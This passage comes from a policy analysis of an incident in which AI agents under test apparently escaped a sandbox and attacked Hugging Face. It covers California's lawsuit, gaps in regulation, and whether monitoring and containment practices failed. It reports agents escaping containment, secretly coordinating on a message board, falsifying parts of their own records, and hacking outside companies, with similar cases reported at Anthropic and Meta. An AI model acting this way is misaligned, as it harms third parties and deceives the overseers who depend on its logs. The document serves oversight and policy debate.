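Most guidance on deploying agents barely covers tests like this one. Singapore's IMDA gives model developers no duties. The Five Eyes agencies sensibly advise companies to test agents in isolation before deploying them, but they treat testing as the safe stage, and by July 2026 a test could endanger outsiders. AIUC-1 applies to agents that companies put into use, and the EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market.

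California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But the Act counts only very large losses as catastrophic. KQED reports that developers must notify the state of an incident within 15 days only if it injures or kills someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under this law to report the break-in, and a report to the state would not have been public anyway.

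OpenAI did have a more specific obligation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when California cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. It applied only to OpenAI, so other developers running similar tests had no reason to follow it.

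### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these claims, so they should be kept separate from what others have established.

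| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | Independent finding from records OpenAI supplied |
| OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it | OpenAI's account, as reported by KQED and cited by California | Admitted by OpenAI |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California, citing an admission to its investigators | Allegation; California says OpenAI has withheld details |
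| OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before | California | Allegation |
| OpenAI broke its own internal safety policies | California | Allegation |

Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without details of the incidents, which could range from blocked attempts to serious intrusions.

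*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions.

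California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Customers can rely on a company's precautions only if it discloses them, but the company may then have to defend them in court. If the state wins on this point alone, other developers may decide to publish less. A minimum duty to disclose how they contain and monitor their tests would prevent them from withholding that information.

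Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit brought another suit against OpenAI in September. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama has begun investigating the company. These cases could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but compensating Hugging Face is a separate matter.

### Changes after the break-in

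OpenAI first promised to investigate jointly with Hugging Face and to strengthen safeguards for training and evaluations, City & State PA (2026) reported. In August it announced that it would also slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal. This was a costly promise for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but outsiders can do little to check whether OpenAI kept it.

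The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October are the clearest change in official guidance, and they would have addressed much of what went wrong in July. They advise developers to notify the government of incidents but don't cover when to notify a company attacked by their agents, and that notice is what Hugging Face most needed.

The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers the break-in, because the agents compromised OpenAI's own controls. It probably doesn't cover the gym booking, because Bird's agent got around the booking company's restrictions, and Bird had set few controls of his own for it to compromise. A definition based on the operator's controls can miss harm to outsiders when a careless operator has set none.

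The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. METR's own work at OpenAI was a useful start, but it depended on the company's invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted legislation to require investigations of incidents above a set severity, with editorial independence for the investigators. Developers could then no longer avoid scrutiny of those incidents by withholding an invitation.

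### Neglected practices or outdated ones

The gym incident largely supports one interpretation of these events, which is that the existing practices were good enough and people failed to apply them. Checking who owns a reservation is basic web security, and the 2023 white paper already recommended human approval for high-stakes actions. The one outdated idea is that an agent given a low-risk task is itself low-risk.

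Monitoring offers the strongest support for this reading of the break-in. The message board appeared on the evening of 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so even a monitor that took two days to raise an alarm could have been in time. OpenAI had access to the agents' reasoning and actions, yet Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Some agents falsified parts of their own records, but a monitor would still have had plenty of accurate material. Wijk and colleagues found falsification in only about 7% of the records they evaluated, and always on a small scale.

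The opposite reading is that the practices themselves had fallen behind. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This reading is more persuasive about containment. OpenAI used a sandbox, as the white paper recommended, but it failed, as Shavit and colleagues had feared, and the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The seven practices also don't address agents secretly organising in groups, which made the July attack much larger than any single agent could have managed.

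Similar failures at Anthropic and Meta also suggest a shared weakness. RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. OpenAI therefore has some grounds to complain about being singled out. But under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, the other incidents would not excuse OpenAI if better monitoring was available and affordable.

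Each reading fits part of the break-in. The containment practice was out of date, while the monitoring practice was sound and OpenAI either did not apply it or applied it badly. The available evidence doesn't show which, because METR did not examine OpenAI's oversight and California's account of it is untested. If OpenAI had no adequate monitor, a revised baseline should require developers to run one during internal tests. If it had one and staff missed the alarms, the baseline should also require a named person with the authority to stop a test, and an automatic stop when nobody responds.
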